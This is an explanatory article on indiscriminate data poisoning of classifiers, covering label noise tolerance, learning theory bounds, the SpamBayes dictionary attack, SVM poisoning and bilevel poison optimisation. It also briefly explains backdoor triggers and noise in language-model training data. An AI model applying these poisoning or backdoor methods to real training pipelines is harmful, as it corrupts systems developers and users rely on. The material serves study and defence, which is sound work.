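# Indiscriminate data poisoning: random noise and unknowingly corrupted training data

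## What is indiscriminate data poisoning?

Indiscriminate data poisoning is corruption of a machine-learning model's training data that makes the model do worse on inputs in general, rather than on particular ones. The bad data can be random noise, noise that an attacker computed to do as much harm as possible, or garbage that a developer unknowingly collected from the internet. Researchers also call it untargeted poisoning or availability poisoning, and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) treats all three names as one attack. "Availability" comes from computer security, where an attack on availability denies legitimate users the use of a system.

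### A small image classifier

Most poisoning research concerns image classifiers, and the usual small example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image is a 28 × 28 grid of greyscale pixels, labelled with the digit it shows, from 0 to 9. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

A classifier for these images is a mathematical function that turns 784 pixel values into ten probabilities, one for each digit. The function contains adjustable numbers, its weights, for which the usual symbol is w. Training means finding good values for them, and for that the developer needs a measure of error, the loss. A common loss for a single image is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01, so confident mistakes cost a great deal. Over N training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the training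 loss is the average

L(w) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; w).

Gradient descent makes this average small, one step at a time. At each step the computer calculates the gradient ∇L, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

w ← w − η∇L(w),

where η is the step size. In practice each step uses only a batch of the data. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used batches of 1,000 images and went through a training set of 42,000 images a hundred times, which comes to about 4,200 steps.

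The gradient is an average over the examples in a batch, so every example affects how the weights change. An image of a 7 labelled "1" shifts the weights towards values that classify that shape as a 1. One such image in a batch of 1,000 has little effect because the correctly labelled images outweigh it. The damage depends on how many bad examples there are and whether their effects add up or cancel out.

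A model with low training loss may still do poorly on new images, so developers keep some data out of training. They use the validation set to judge the model during development, for instance when choosing the step size. They use the test set only at the end, and the share of its images that the model labels correctly is the test accuracy. Lu and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into 42,000 for training and 18,000 for validation. On clean data, their simplest model, logistic regression (a single layer of weights), reached a test accuracy of 92.35%. A three-layer neural network reached 98.04%, and a convolutional network, which passes small filters across the image, reached 99.13%, or 87 mistakes in 10,000.

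Those figures are the baseline for measuring an attack. The accuracy drop is the test accuracy after training on clean data minus the test accuracy after training on poisoned data, in percentage points. The test images are clean in both cases.

### Targeted attacks and backdoors

Two other kinds of poisoning, targeted and backdoor attacks, leave overall accuracy mostly unchanged. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, illustrate the difference with a classifier that tells dogs from parrots. An indiscriminate attacker swaps labels between the two classes, which skews the boundary between them and raises the error on future pictures of either animal. A targeted attacker tries to make the model classify one specific picture of a dog as a parrot, while nearly every other picture is still classified correctly. A backdoor attacker adds a yellow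 sticker to some training pictures and labels them all "parrot". The trained model then works normally until someone shows it a picture with the sticker, which is called the trigger. A backdoor attacker therefore has to tamper with inputs both during training and when using the model.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared an indiscriminate attack with a backdoor attack on 8,000 MNIST training images. When they gave a fifth of the images random wrong labels, the test accuracy of logistic regression fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. For the backdoor, they added a white square of 3 × 3 pixels to the corner of a fifth of the images and relabelled those images as 0. Accuracy on clean test images fell by only 0.25 points, which is five images in their test set of 2,000 and well within chance. But when they added the square to test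 images of other digits, the model classified 98.8% of them as 0.

A backdoored model keeps its good accuracy, but an indiscriminate attack works by lowering accuracy, which limits where an attacker can use it. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), Cinà, Grosse and colleagues point out that a dishonest contractor who trains a model for a customer could not use this attack, because the model would fail the customer's acceptance check. The attack applies when developers train their own models on data from elsewhere.

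*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) used "indiscriminate" only for the breadth of an attacker's aim and "availability" for the kind of harm. Under that definition, an intruder who wanted to get any break-in past a detector, no matter which, was indiscriminate. The word now describes only attacks that degrade the model as a whole. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies these as availability attacks. It classifies targeted and backdoor poisoning as integrity attacks, in which the system still runs but gives the answers an attacker wants.

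### Three ways to corrupt a dataset

The easiest way to poison a training set is to add data to it. An attacker can seldom edit a developer's existing database, as Biggio, Nelson and Laskov observed in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), but can often supply new data, such as malware samples for a public repository or pages for a web crawler to collect. Lu and colleagues concentrate on added data for the same reason.

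An attacker can poison a dataset by giving unaltered images the wrong labels, but this requires some influence over the labelling, which attackers often lack. In NIST's example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but anti-virus signatures determine whether it is labelled malicious. An attacker in that position can alter only the inputs, which produces clean-label poison. This is harder to spot by eye because each label still fits its example.

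The remaining method perturbs the examples already in the dataset, typically by shifting each image's pixels by small computed amounts. This requires access to the data itself, which Lu and colleagues consider less realistic for an outside attacker. The method makes more sense for owners who want to publish their pictures without letting anyone train on them. A dataset in which every example is perturbed this way is called unlearnable examples.

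These methods mix freely. An added image may carry a false label, or a true label and perturbed pixels.

### How much poison: ε and λ

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, singled out the fraction of training data under the attacker's control as an important limit on any attack. There are two ways to state it. The poison ratio, ε, is the number of bad examples added per clean example. The poison share, λ, is the bad examples as a fraction of the whole mixed dataset. With N clean examples there are εN bad ones and (1 + ε)N in all, so

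λ = ε/(1 + ε) and, the other way round, ε = λ/(1 − λ).

For the 42,000 clean training images above, the conversion works out as follows.

| Poison ratio ε | Bad images added | Images in all | Poison share λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,260 | 43,260 | 2.9% |
| 25% | 10,500 | 52,500 | 20% |
| 100% (ε = 1) | 42,000 | 84,000 | 50% |
| 10,000% (ε = 100) | 4,200,000 | 4,242,000 | 99% |

The choice between the two numbers matters mainly when they are large, because at small values they are almost the same. At ε = 100%, half the training set is still clean. An attacker who only adds data can never bring λ to 100%. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, identify λ = 100% with unlearnable examples, where the attacker may alter the entire training set.

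The same λ can describe somewhat different situations, depending on whether the bad examples replace clean data or are added to it. When Khan and Abusaqer changed the labels on 20% of their 8,000 examples, they turned 1,600 good examples into bad ones. This gives λ = 20%, or one bad example for every four good ones. But the developer has also lost those 1,600 good examples, whereas added poison leaves all the clean data in place.

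### Attackers, vandals and accidents

Bad data has three sources. An attacker may compute an optimised poison, choosing each example to do the most damage after training. An attacker may instead supply plain noise, such as wrong labels chosen at random. Or the data may be corrupted without an attacker. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists several causes of meaningless text in web data: character decoding errors, websites' anti-crawler measures, and the huge number of unmaintained sites.

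For the developer these come to the same problem. Training on a mixed dataset means minimising

L(w) = (1 − λ) L_clean(w) + λ L_bad(w),

the average loss on the clean examples and the average loss on the bad ones, each weighted by its share. In their 2023 paper Lu and colleagues use this mixture for poison that an attacker has designed. Ru and colleagues use it for garbled text, under the name of the Huber contamination model. Who produced the bad examples, and why, appears nowhere in the formula. Developers have only the pile of data in front of them, with nothing to mark which examples belong to which term. What they can do about it is also the same in each case: remove suspicious examples (sanitisation), change the training procedure so that odd examples count for less, or check the model against data they trust.

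Deliberate poison and accidentally corrupted data contain different kinds of bad examples, so the amount of damage they do also differs. An attacker can also study a filter and design poison to get past it, whereas accidental corruption does not adapt to filters, although there may be far more of it.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs information to predict how training on a poison will affect the model, and so to compute a good one. In their 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. The weakest attacker has only the training data, which is enough to flip labels. A better-informed attacker also knows the model and the training procedure, and can simulate the developer's training run. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the test data as well. Lu and colleagues assume the middle level, partly because companies tend to keep their test data private.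 Their simulated attacker uses the 18,000 validation images in place of the test data and looks for poison that raises the loss on them.

For the same scale, NIST uses the terms white-box for full knowledge, black-box for little or none, and grey-box for anything in between. Researchers often assume the attacker knows more than is likely. Barreno and colleagues defended this in 2010 as common practice in security, where overestimating an opponent is safer than underestimating one.

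An attacker who does not know the model can train a substitute, compute poison against it, and hope the poison also works on the real model. Lu and colleagues tested this on MNIST with ε = 3%. Poison computed against logistic regression lowered that model's accuracy by 2.79 points, but lowered a convolutional network's by only 0.27. Poison computed against the convolutional network lowered that network's accuracy by 1.11 points and logistic regression's by 3.22, more than the poison made for logistic regression did. These results suggest that not knowing the model is a serious handicap only if the attacker picks the wrong substitute, though the test covered just three small models on one easy dataset.

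Plain noise requires hardly any of this knowledge, which is its main attraction as a weapon.

### From spam filters to scraped data

Michael Kearns and Ming Li analysed learning in the presence of malicious errors in 1988, before the first known poisoning attack, which NIST dates to 2006. In that attack, Perdisci and colleagues misled a system that generates signatures for computer worms. Barreno and colleagues published their first classification of attacks the same year. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the spam filter SpamBayes in 2008. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked support vector machines, a widely used type of classifier, with wrong labels in 2011 and with computed examples in 2012. Muñoz-González and colleagues extended the use of computed examples to neural networks in 2017. Huang and colleagues and Fowl and colleagues published work on unlearnable examples in 2021, and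 Lu, Kamath and Yu published two studies of neural networks, in 2022 and 2023. In 2025 Ru and colleagues studied random noise in the scraped text that language models learn from.

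## How much random noise can a classifier absorb?

A neural network can learn to classify images well from a dataset in which almost all the labels are random, if the dataset also contains enough correct ones. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* by keeping a fixed set of correctly labelled images and adding more and more copies of them with random labels. They tested the networks on clean data. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes).

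| Dataset | Network | Random labels per clean label (ε) | Poison share λ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4-layer convolutional | 100 | 99% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 101-layer residual | 10 | 91% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 18-layer residual | 5 | 83% | 70% (top-5) |

A residual network is a convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the model's five best guesses. These networks are old and small, but simple counting explains most of their tolerance for noise.

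### Eleven labels out of 101

At ε = 100, each MNIST image appears 101 times in the training set, once with its correct label and 100 times with a random digit. About 10 of the 100 random labels are also correct, because a random digit is right one time in ten. The correct digit therefore gets about 11 labels, while each of the nine wrong digits gets about 10.

The correct label's lead is too small to detect in a single image. The number of times a given digit comes up in 100 random draws varies by about 3 either way, so for many images some wrong digit will appear more often than the correct one by chance. The correct label leads reliably only across thousands of similar images.

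Given enough of them, a lead of any size is sufficient. Rolnick and colleagues write the average loss for an image with m possible classes as

−(1/(1 + ε)) log p_true − (ε/(m(1 + ε))) Σ log p_k,

where p_true is the model's probability for the correct class and the sum runs over all m classes. This is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies of the labels. For MNIST at ε = 100, that means 10.9% for the correct digit and 9.9% for each of the others. The model is then hardly confident at all, but a classifier outputs the most probable digit, and that is still the right one.

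Random noise leaves the best possible classifier unchanged as long as the true label remains the most common one for each kind of image. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) call this immunity in *Label Noise*. A learner that minimizes errors on the noisy labels also minimizes errors on the true ones, even without knowing that there is any noise.

### How the errors cancel

The same thing happens step by step during gradient descent. Each training example raises the model's score for the digit on its label and lowers the scores for the other nine. The effects of ten similar images with ten different labels cancel out, at least while the model gives all the digits equal probability. If the model already gives one digit a higher probability, the random labels push the probabilities back towards equal. Correct labels for similar images all shift the scores in the same direction, so their effects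 add up.

Within one batch the cancellation is incomplete. Rolnick and colleagues used batches of 128 images, and at ε = 100 such a batch contains on average only 1.3 images from the clean set. Making the batch four times as large quadruples the contribution of the clean images but only doubles the uncancelled error from the random labels, because the sum of random errors grows with the square root of their number. Rolnick and colleagues therefore describe label noise as shrinking the effective batch size. They trained a two-layer convolutional network on MNIST with batches of 32 to 256 images, and the larger batches gave better accuracy under noise. When they imitated an infinitely large batch by training on the averaged loss above, accuracy did not fall as ε rose.

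Smaller steps help for a similar reason, since each batch then moves the weights less. On CIFAR-10 the best step size fell as the noise increased. For the main experiments, Rolnick and colleagues tried four step sizes at each noise level and kept whichever worked best, so the accuracies in the table come from training tuned to the noise. A developer who kept the settings chosen for clean data might get lower accuracy.

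All of this depends on the errors being random. An attacker who computes the bad examples can make their effects add up instead.

### Where the tolerance ends

Cancellation fails when the errors favour one wrong label. Rolnick and colleagues tested this on MNIST at ε = 20, where uniform noise gives the correct digit 14.3% of the labels and each wrong digit 9.5%. They gradually skewed the noise until the most common wrong digit was as frequent as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two digits were almost equally frequent. Favouring a wrong digit picked at random did slightly more damage than favouring one that networks easily confuse with the true digit.

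How much noise a classifier can absorb depends on the error rate for each kind of image, rather than the rate across the whole dataset. If most annotators label coyotes as wolves, the model will learn that coyotes are wolves, even if coyotes are so rare that 99% of all the labels are correct. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gives a numerical example with two kinds of input, a and b, which should both be labelled positive. Input a makes up 10% of the data and has the wrong label 60% of the time. Input b makes up the other 90% and has the wrong label 48% of the time. Fewer than half of all the labels are wrong (49.2%), but a rule that labels a negative and b positive disagrees with only 47.2% of them, so a learner that looks for the best fit will choose that rule over the correct one. Zhu and colleagues prove that wherever the most common label is wrong, a learner with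 only the noisy data cannot eliminate its error, however much data it has.

Training also fails when there is too little clean data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean labels at ε = 10 and about 10,000 at ε = 50. Including the noisy examples, the datasets contained about 22,000 and 510,000 examples. Accuracy fell steeply below these thresholds, and extra data made little difference well above them. An 18-layer residual network on ImageNet followed a similar pattern.

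Small models did much worse. At ε = 100, a perceptron, which has a single layer of weights, reached 40% on MNIST, compared with 91% for the convolutional network. Logistic regression, which lost seven points in Khan and Abusaqer's test, is also a single-layer model. One likely reason is that the counting argument assumes a model that can reproduce the label frequencies for every kind of image, and a single-layer model is not flexible enough to do that.

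### What noise costs in data

Angluin and Laird worked out how much extra data a learner needs to overcome random label noise. They considered examples with two possible labels, where each label has the same probability η of being wrong, independently of the others. (Here η is the noise rate, not the step size in gradient descent.) At η = 1/2 the labels contain no information, so η must be lower.

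Their illustration is a customs official who is learning to recognise smugglers and has N candidate rules to choose from. Take a rule that is wrong about a fraction d of travellers. It disagrees with the recorded label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. Its rate of disagreement is therefore

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees at the rate η. The gap between a bad rule and the correct one is thus d(1 − 2η), which shrinks to nothing as η approaches 1/2. To detect a gap of size s in random data takes a number of examples proportional to 1/s², just as a close election needs a larger poll. If the official will accept an error of up to t, and a chance δ of ending up with a worse rule than that, it is enough to pick the rule with the fewest disagreements on

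(2 / (t²(1 − 2η)²)) · ln(2N/δ)

examples. The noise enters only through the factor 1/(1 − 2η)². In Angluin and Laird's illustration, t = 0.2 and δ = 0.02. With 1,000 candidate rules, the formula gives these numbers:

| Noise rate η | Factor 1/(1 − 2η)² | Examples sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about 580 |
| 0.4 | 25 | about 14,400 |
| 0.45 | 100 | about 57,600 |
| 0.49 | 2,500 | about 1.4 million |

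An official who knew that every label was correct could manage with far fewer than 580, because a single disagreement would rule out a candidate. A separate calculation for that case gives 54.

Malicious errors are harder to overcome than random ones. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li that, for a very wide class of problems, no learning method can be sure of succeeding if an adversary controls a share of the examples as large as the error the learner will accept. A learner who wants at most 5% error can overcome 40% random noise with 25 times the data, but no amount of data guarantees success against 5% malicious examples.

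Zhu and colleagues extend the analysis to any number of classes. They measure the noise by κ, the ratio of the true label's lead over its rivals in the noisy data to its lead in the clean data. If an image certainly belongs to one class, but its noisy label is right 60% of the time and one particular wrong label comes up 30% of the time, then κ = 0.3. For two classes with random noise, κ = 1 − 2η. Zhu and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on the extra error after training on n examples, and both shrink in proportion to 1/(κ√n). To keep the extra error constant, n must therefore grow as 1/κ², which for two classes is the same factor that Angluin and Laird found.

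We can use this to check the theory against Rolnick and colleagues' experiments. With ε random labels per clean one, κ = 1/(1 + ε), whatever the number of classes. The total amount of data needed should then grow as (1 + ε)², and the clean part of it as 1 + ε. Going from ε = 10 to ε = 50 should therefore multiply the number of clean labels needed by 51/11, or about 4.6. The measured requirement rose from 2,000 to 10,000 clean labels, a factor of 5, and Rolnick and colleagues describe the growth as slightly faster than linear. The agreement is surprisingly good, considering that Zhu and colleagues' upper limit assumes a model of restricted flexibility and neural networks are highly flexible.

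### Wrong labels, wrong pictures and white noise

Randomly labelled images do more harm when they resemble the real training images. Rolnick and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and added randomly labelled images from three sources. Images from CIFAR-10 itself lowered accuracy the most. Images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, lowered it about half as much. White noise, meaning random pixels with the same average brightness and spread as the real photographs, did not noticeably lower accuracy at any ratio tested.

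The likely explanation is that a false label matters only if the model later has to classify something similar. A photograph of a cat labelled "truck" conflicts with the correctly labelled cats. Random pixels don't resemble any photograph, so the network can learn any label for them without changing how it classifies cats. A scraped image collection probably falls between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as Rolnick and colleagues suggest, because some of its errors will be relevant pictures with wrong labels and others will be unrelated pictures. The closest equivalent to white noise in text is the garbled web data that Ru and colleagues studied, though a language model has to predict the text itself rather than a label.

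Most earlier experiments replaced correct labels with wrong ones instead of adding noise to an intact dataset. Rolnick and colleagues separated the two effects and found that losing correct examples does more damage than adding wrong ones. At ε = 50, 98% of the training data is poisoned, whichever way the noise is introduced. Adding 3 million randomly labelled images to MNIST's 60,000 training images leaves all the clean ones intact, six times as many as the network needs for 90% accuracy. Randomising labels within the original 60,000 to reach the same proportion leaves fewer than 1,200 clean images, and training fails.

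For an attacker who can only add data, plain noise is therefore a very weak way to attack a large, clean dataset. But it does increase the developer's computing time, because one pass through a dataset with ε = 50 takes 51 times as long.

### Networks that memorise random labels

One famous experiment seems to contradict this. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained several standard networks on the data. A version of the Inception network with 1.6 million weights learned the random training labels with 100% accuracy. It scored 9.78% on test images, which is about chance, while the same network trained on the true labels with the same settings scored 85.75%. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reproduced 95.2% of more than a million random labels. Memorising random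 labels took only a small multiple of the usual training time.

Networks that can memorise noise can still learn from partly mislabelled data, as Rolnick and colleagues' networks did. Zhang and colleagues' fully random dataset left nothing to learn except the noise, because no label was more common than any other among examples of the same class. Zhang and colleagues also tried intermediate levels of noise, randomising each label with a probability p between 0 and 1. The networks still fitted every training label, including the false ones, but their test error rose steadily with p and reached 90%, the error rate of pure guessing, only when all the labels were random. When only some labels were random, the networks learned the remaining pattern and memorised the exceptions.

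Zhang and colleagues also gave each image only one label, which a network can memorise. In Rolnick and colleagues' main experiments, the same image came with up to 101 conflicting labels, which a classifier cannot memorise because it gives each image only one answer. To test whether this fully explained their good results, Rolnick and colleagues took 2,500 clean MNIST images and added noisy labels either to the same images or to images that appeared nowhere else in the training set. Accuracy was practically the same either way. However, MNIST has only 57,500 other images, enough for ε = 23, so the test does not rule out that memorisation would do more damage at ε = 100 if every noisy image were new.

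Researchers have not settled why a network that has memorised false labels can still do well on new images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) takes the puzzle from Zhang and colleagues' results, in which a large network fitted random labels almost perfectly. It should have been unable to do so if training restricted it to simple functions. Because a network can fit wrong labels this well, a developer cannot treat a training loss near zero as evidence that the labels are right.

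### Noise in pre-trained models

Few developers now train an image classifier from scratch. Most start with a model that someone else has pre-trained on a large dataset and adapt it to their own task, so label noise can enter at either stage.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, studied noise at the first stage, a subject they call noisy model learning. They changed up to 30% of ImageNet's labels to random wrong ones and pre-trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on each version. A longer follow-up, *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (2024), added the vision transformer ViT-B-16, a larger model of a newer type. Accuracy on ImageNet's clean validation images fell as follows.

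| Labels replaced | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.96% | 78.70% |
| 5% | 79.18% | 78.13% |
| 10% | 78.61% | 77.19% |
| 20% | 76.27% | 74.67% |
| 30% | 73.11% | 68.12% |

Mislabeling a tenth of the data lowered performance by about one and a half points. At 30%, the larger model lost 10.6 points and the smaller one 6.9, so Rolnick and colleagues' finding that bigger networks tolerate more noise does not hold for every pair of designs.

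Chen and colleagues then froze the pre-trained networks and trained a new final layer on each of 14 other image datasets, from flowers to satellite pictures. When the test images came from the same source as the images used to train this layer, models pre-trained with 5% or 10% noise did slightly better than the clean one. But accuracy fell with every increase in pre-training noise, starting from the first 5%, when the test images were of an unfamiliar kind, such as sketches or clip art for a layer trained on photographs. They found the same pattern when they pre-trained models on up to 27 million images with captions and made noise by swapping captions between images.

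Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the features, the list of numbers the network computes from each image before the final layer. A standard decomposition of the features gives strengths σ₁, σ₂, and so on, one for each independent direction in which the features vary. They computed two measures from sᵢ, each direction's share of the total strength. The entropy −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ is high when the variation spreads over many directions, and −log s₁ is high when the strongest direction has a small share. Both rose with the noise. They suggest that a little extra spread helps the new final layer on familiar data, whereas the strongest direction carries over best to unfamiliar data. This explanation fits the results, but the evidence is a correlation across a handful of noise levels.

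These results qualify the 2017 findings of Rolnick and colleagues, who tested their networks only on images like the training images. Mild noise looks harmless or even useful on such tests, but a developer who relies on them may miss damage that appears only on new kinds of input.

Retraining more of the network reduces the damage. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on the new task, the differences between clean and noisy ResNet-50 models nearly disappeared, although a clear gap remained for ViT-B-16. *Good Enough?* (2025) reports a similar result for outlining organs in medical scans. Models pre-trained on poor outlines did badly on that data, but after fine-tuning on clean outlines they did about as well as models pre-trained on much better ones.

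Noise in the developer's own, smaller dataset can do more damage. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) randomly replaced some of the labels in two medical datasets, then trained a small two-layer classifier on frozen features from DINOv2, a vision model pre-trained without labels. Balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, fell from 98.5% to 89.4% on eight types of blood cell when 40% of the labels were random. On eight types of skin lesion, it fell from 68.4% to 58.3% with only 10% noise, and to 45.4% with 40%.

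The skin dataset is very uneven, which probably explains much of the difference. Rare classes run short of correctly labelled examples long before the dataset as a whole does. The dataset has 12,875 pictures of ordinary moles but only 239 of the rarest lesion. Random errors at a rate of 40% would leave about 143 of the 239 with the right label, and would put the rare lesion's label on roughly 700 moles.

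Errors between similar-looking classes did more harm than random ones on the blood cells (82.3% at a 40% error rate) but less on the skin lesions (53.6%), so neither pattern of noise is always worse. On the blood cells with 40% random labels, a training method that keeps the model close to its early predictions, before memorisation sets in, reached 97.3%, which shows how much usable information survives.

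Pre-training without labels is attractive here because wrong labels cannot affect it. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) reports that this kind of pre-training, done on the noisy dataset itself, made the final classifier more accurate and more useful for finding mislabelled examples. Zhu and colleagues ignored the noise altogether. They trained a single layer, which has little capacity to memorise, on features learned without labels, and got the best results to date on CIFAR-N, a version of the CIFAR data with real annotators' mistakes.

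Human errors can do more harm than random noise. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that BERT, an early language model from Google, held up well when fine-tuned on text with artificial label noise, but did substantially worse when the errors were realistic and depended on the individual text. People tend to get the same hard cases wrong rather than spreading their errors evenly, as random noise does.

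## Why does computed noise do more damage than random noise?

Computed noise does more damage because an attacker can choose bad examples that all shift the model the same way, while random errors largely cancel out. This is easiest to see in a model simple enough to work through by hand, such as an early spam filter.

### An email that contains the whole dictionary

SpamBayes is an open-source spam filter that learns by counting words. It gives each word w a spam score based on the emails it has trained on:

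P(w) = p_S / (p_S + p_H).

Here p_S is the share of spam emails that contain the word, and p_H is the share of legitimate emails that do. A word found only in legitimate mail scores 0, and one found only in spam scores 1. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines the most informative scores in a new email into a number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels an email as spam above 0.9, legitimate at 0.15 or below, and "unsure" in between.

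In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked this system with emails that contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The attack needs no false labels, because the emails are spam and the user or the filter's operator labels them correctly.

Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and the word "invoice" appears in 5 of the spam emails (0.1%) and 50 of the legitimate ones (1%). The word's spam score is 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or 0.09. After the filter trains on 101 dictionary emails labeled as spam, the word appears in 106 of 5,101 spam emails, and its score rises to 0.68. The score of a rarer word, found in five legitimate emails and no spam, rises from 0 to 0.95 (before the adjustment for rare words).

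Random mistakes on the same scale would have almost no effect. If the user accidentally marked 101 ordinary legitimate emails as spam, "invoice" would appear in about one of them, and its score would rise from 0.09 to 0.11. An ordinary email affects only the words it contains, but each dictionary email raises the count of every word in the dictionary.

Nelson and colleagues also worked out that the best possible attack email contains every word the victim might receive, because adding a word to it doesn't change the score of any other word, and a higher word score never makes a new email look less like spam. They simulated this ideal version and tested two practical ones, the dictionary and a list of the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups. The filter had trained on 10,000 real emails, half of them spam. With 101 attack emails of any of the three versions added (λ = 1%),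 it misclassified so much legitimate mail that, in their judgement, most users would gain nothing from it. The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings.

The 1% figure makes the attack look more efficient than it is, because the attack emails are very long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that 204 dictionary emails contain about seven times as many words as the entire original training set. With that many attack emails, λ is 2% when measured in emails but about 88% when measured in words.

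### Moving a single training example

The dictionary attack relies on a formula simple enough for a person to see its weak point. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used a computer to find the weak point of a support vector machine. This model separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible between them. Only the examples at the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary affect its position, so one badly placed example can have a large effect.

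Their attack begins with a mislabeled copy of a training image. The computer calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss on validation images after retraining. It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises this loss fastest, retrains the classifier, and repeats until the loss stops rising. This is gradient ascent, applied to a training example instead of the weights. The steps have to be small because the calculation holds only while the same training examples determine the classifier's boundary.

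Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of MNIST digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single computed image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The lower figures already include the effect of adding the mislabelled image with its pixels unchanged, so nearly all of the increase came from the computed changes. In the run with 7 and 1, the attack image started as a 7 labelled "1", and its lower stroke gradually straightened until it looked more like a 1.

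Ten points or more is a lot of damage for one image, but a training set of 100 images is very small. The results also varied widely between random samples of the data. In addition, the attacker knew the training set and controlled the label of the added image.

### A floor that more data cannot remove

How much damage can an attacker guarantee against the best possible learner? Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered a learner whose examples each have a probability λ of coming from an adversary. The adversary knows the correct rule and the learning method, and can supply any input with any label. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below

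λ/(1 − λ),

which is about 3.1% when λ = 3%. This expression is also the formula that converts λ to ε, so the floor is simply the poison ratio. The result applies to almost any learning problem, and neither more data nor more computing power changes it.

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. In a simplified version, an inbox holds 10,000 emails, 300 of them from an attacker. Of the 9,700 genuine emails, 300 are newsletters. If the user considers newsletters legitimate, the attacker sends 300 newsletters labelled as spam. If the user considers them spam, the attacker sends 300 labelled as legitimate. Either way, the filter receives 300 newsletters with each label and cannot tell which set is genuine. Whichever label it gives newsletters, in one of the two cases it will misclassify all 300 genuine ones, which are 3.1% of the 9,700 genuine emails.

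Random noise cannot create this kind of tie at such a low rate. If 3% of all labels are wrong at random, about 9 of the 300 newsletters are mislabeled, and the correct label keeps a large majority. To produce a tie, random noise would have to mislabel half of the newsletters, and because it ignores the content of an email, it would also have to mislabel half of everything else. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the noise rate essentially limits accuracy under adversarial noise, but not under random label noise below one half. An attacker can put all the bad examples where there is the least evidence, while random noise spreads them in proportion to the data.

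The floor assumes that the learner produces a fixed rule. A filter that tossed a coin for each newsletter would misclassify about half of them in either case, for an error of about 1.5%. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that a learner allowed to randomise can reach half the usual floor, but no lower, with a reasonable amount of data.

The damage also depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who can read the whole dataset and overwrite a chosen share λ of it raises the lowest error a fixed rule can guarantee to 2λ, because overwriting removes correct examples as well as adding incorrect ones. If 600 of the 10,000 emails in an inbox are newsletters, relabelling 300 of them leaves the two labels tied, and the filter can then misclassify all 600, or 6% of the inbox.

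These worst-case limits show that some datasets are this vulnerable, but a given classifier won't necessarily lose 3 points at ε = 3%. Real data may contain no group of examples as convenient as the newsletters, and a real training method may do much worse than the best possible one. The theorem also doesn't show how to find damaging examples for a neural network, where nobody can tell by inspection which images to add.

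### Poisoning as a two-level problem

To find such examples, an attacker has to solve one optimisation problem that contains another. The developer chooses weights w to minimise the training loss f on the clean data and the poison together. The attacker chooses the poison z to maximise the loss ℓ of the finished model on clean validation images. In symbols, the attacker looks for

max over z of ℓ(w\*(z)), where w\*(z) minimises f(z, w).

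Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (here, the attacker) moves first and plans for the best response of a follower (the developer).

A much simpler attack, which maximises the same training loss that the model is trained to minimise, failed when Lu and colleagues tested it on MNIST at ε = 3%. Logistic regression lost 0.02 points of accuracy, and the convolutional network gained 0.42. This is probably because strange poison images can have a high loss themselves while the model still classifies clean images correctly.

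The two-level version has a different difficulty. The validation loss is a function of the validation images and the weights, and the poison appears nowhere in it. If the weights stay fixed, changing a pixel of a poison image has no effect on the validation loss, so the gradient is zero and gradient ascent cannot start. The poison affects the result only by changing the weights that training arrives at. By the chain rule,

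dℓ/dz = (dℓ/dw\*) · (dw\*/dz).

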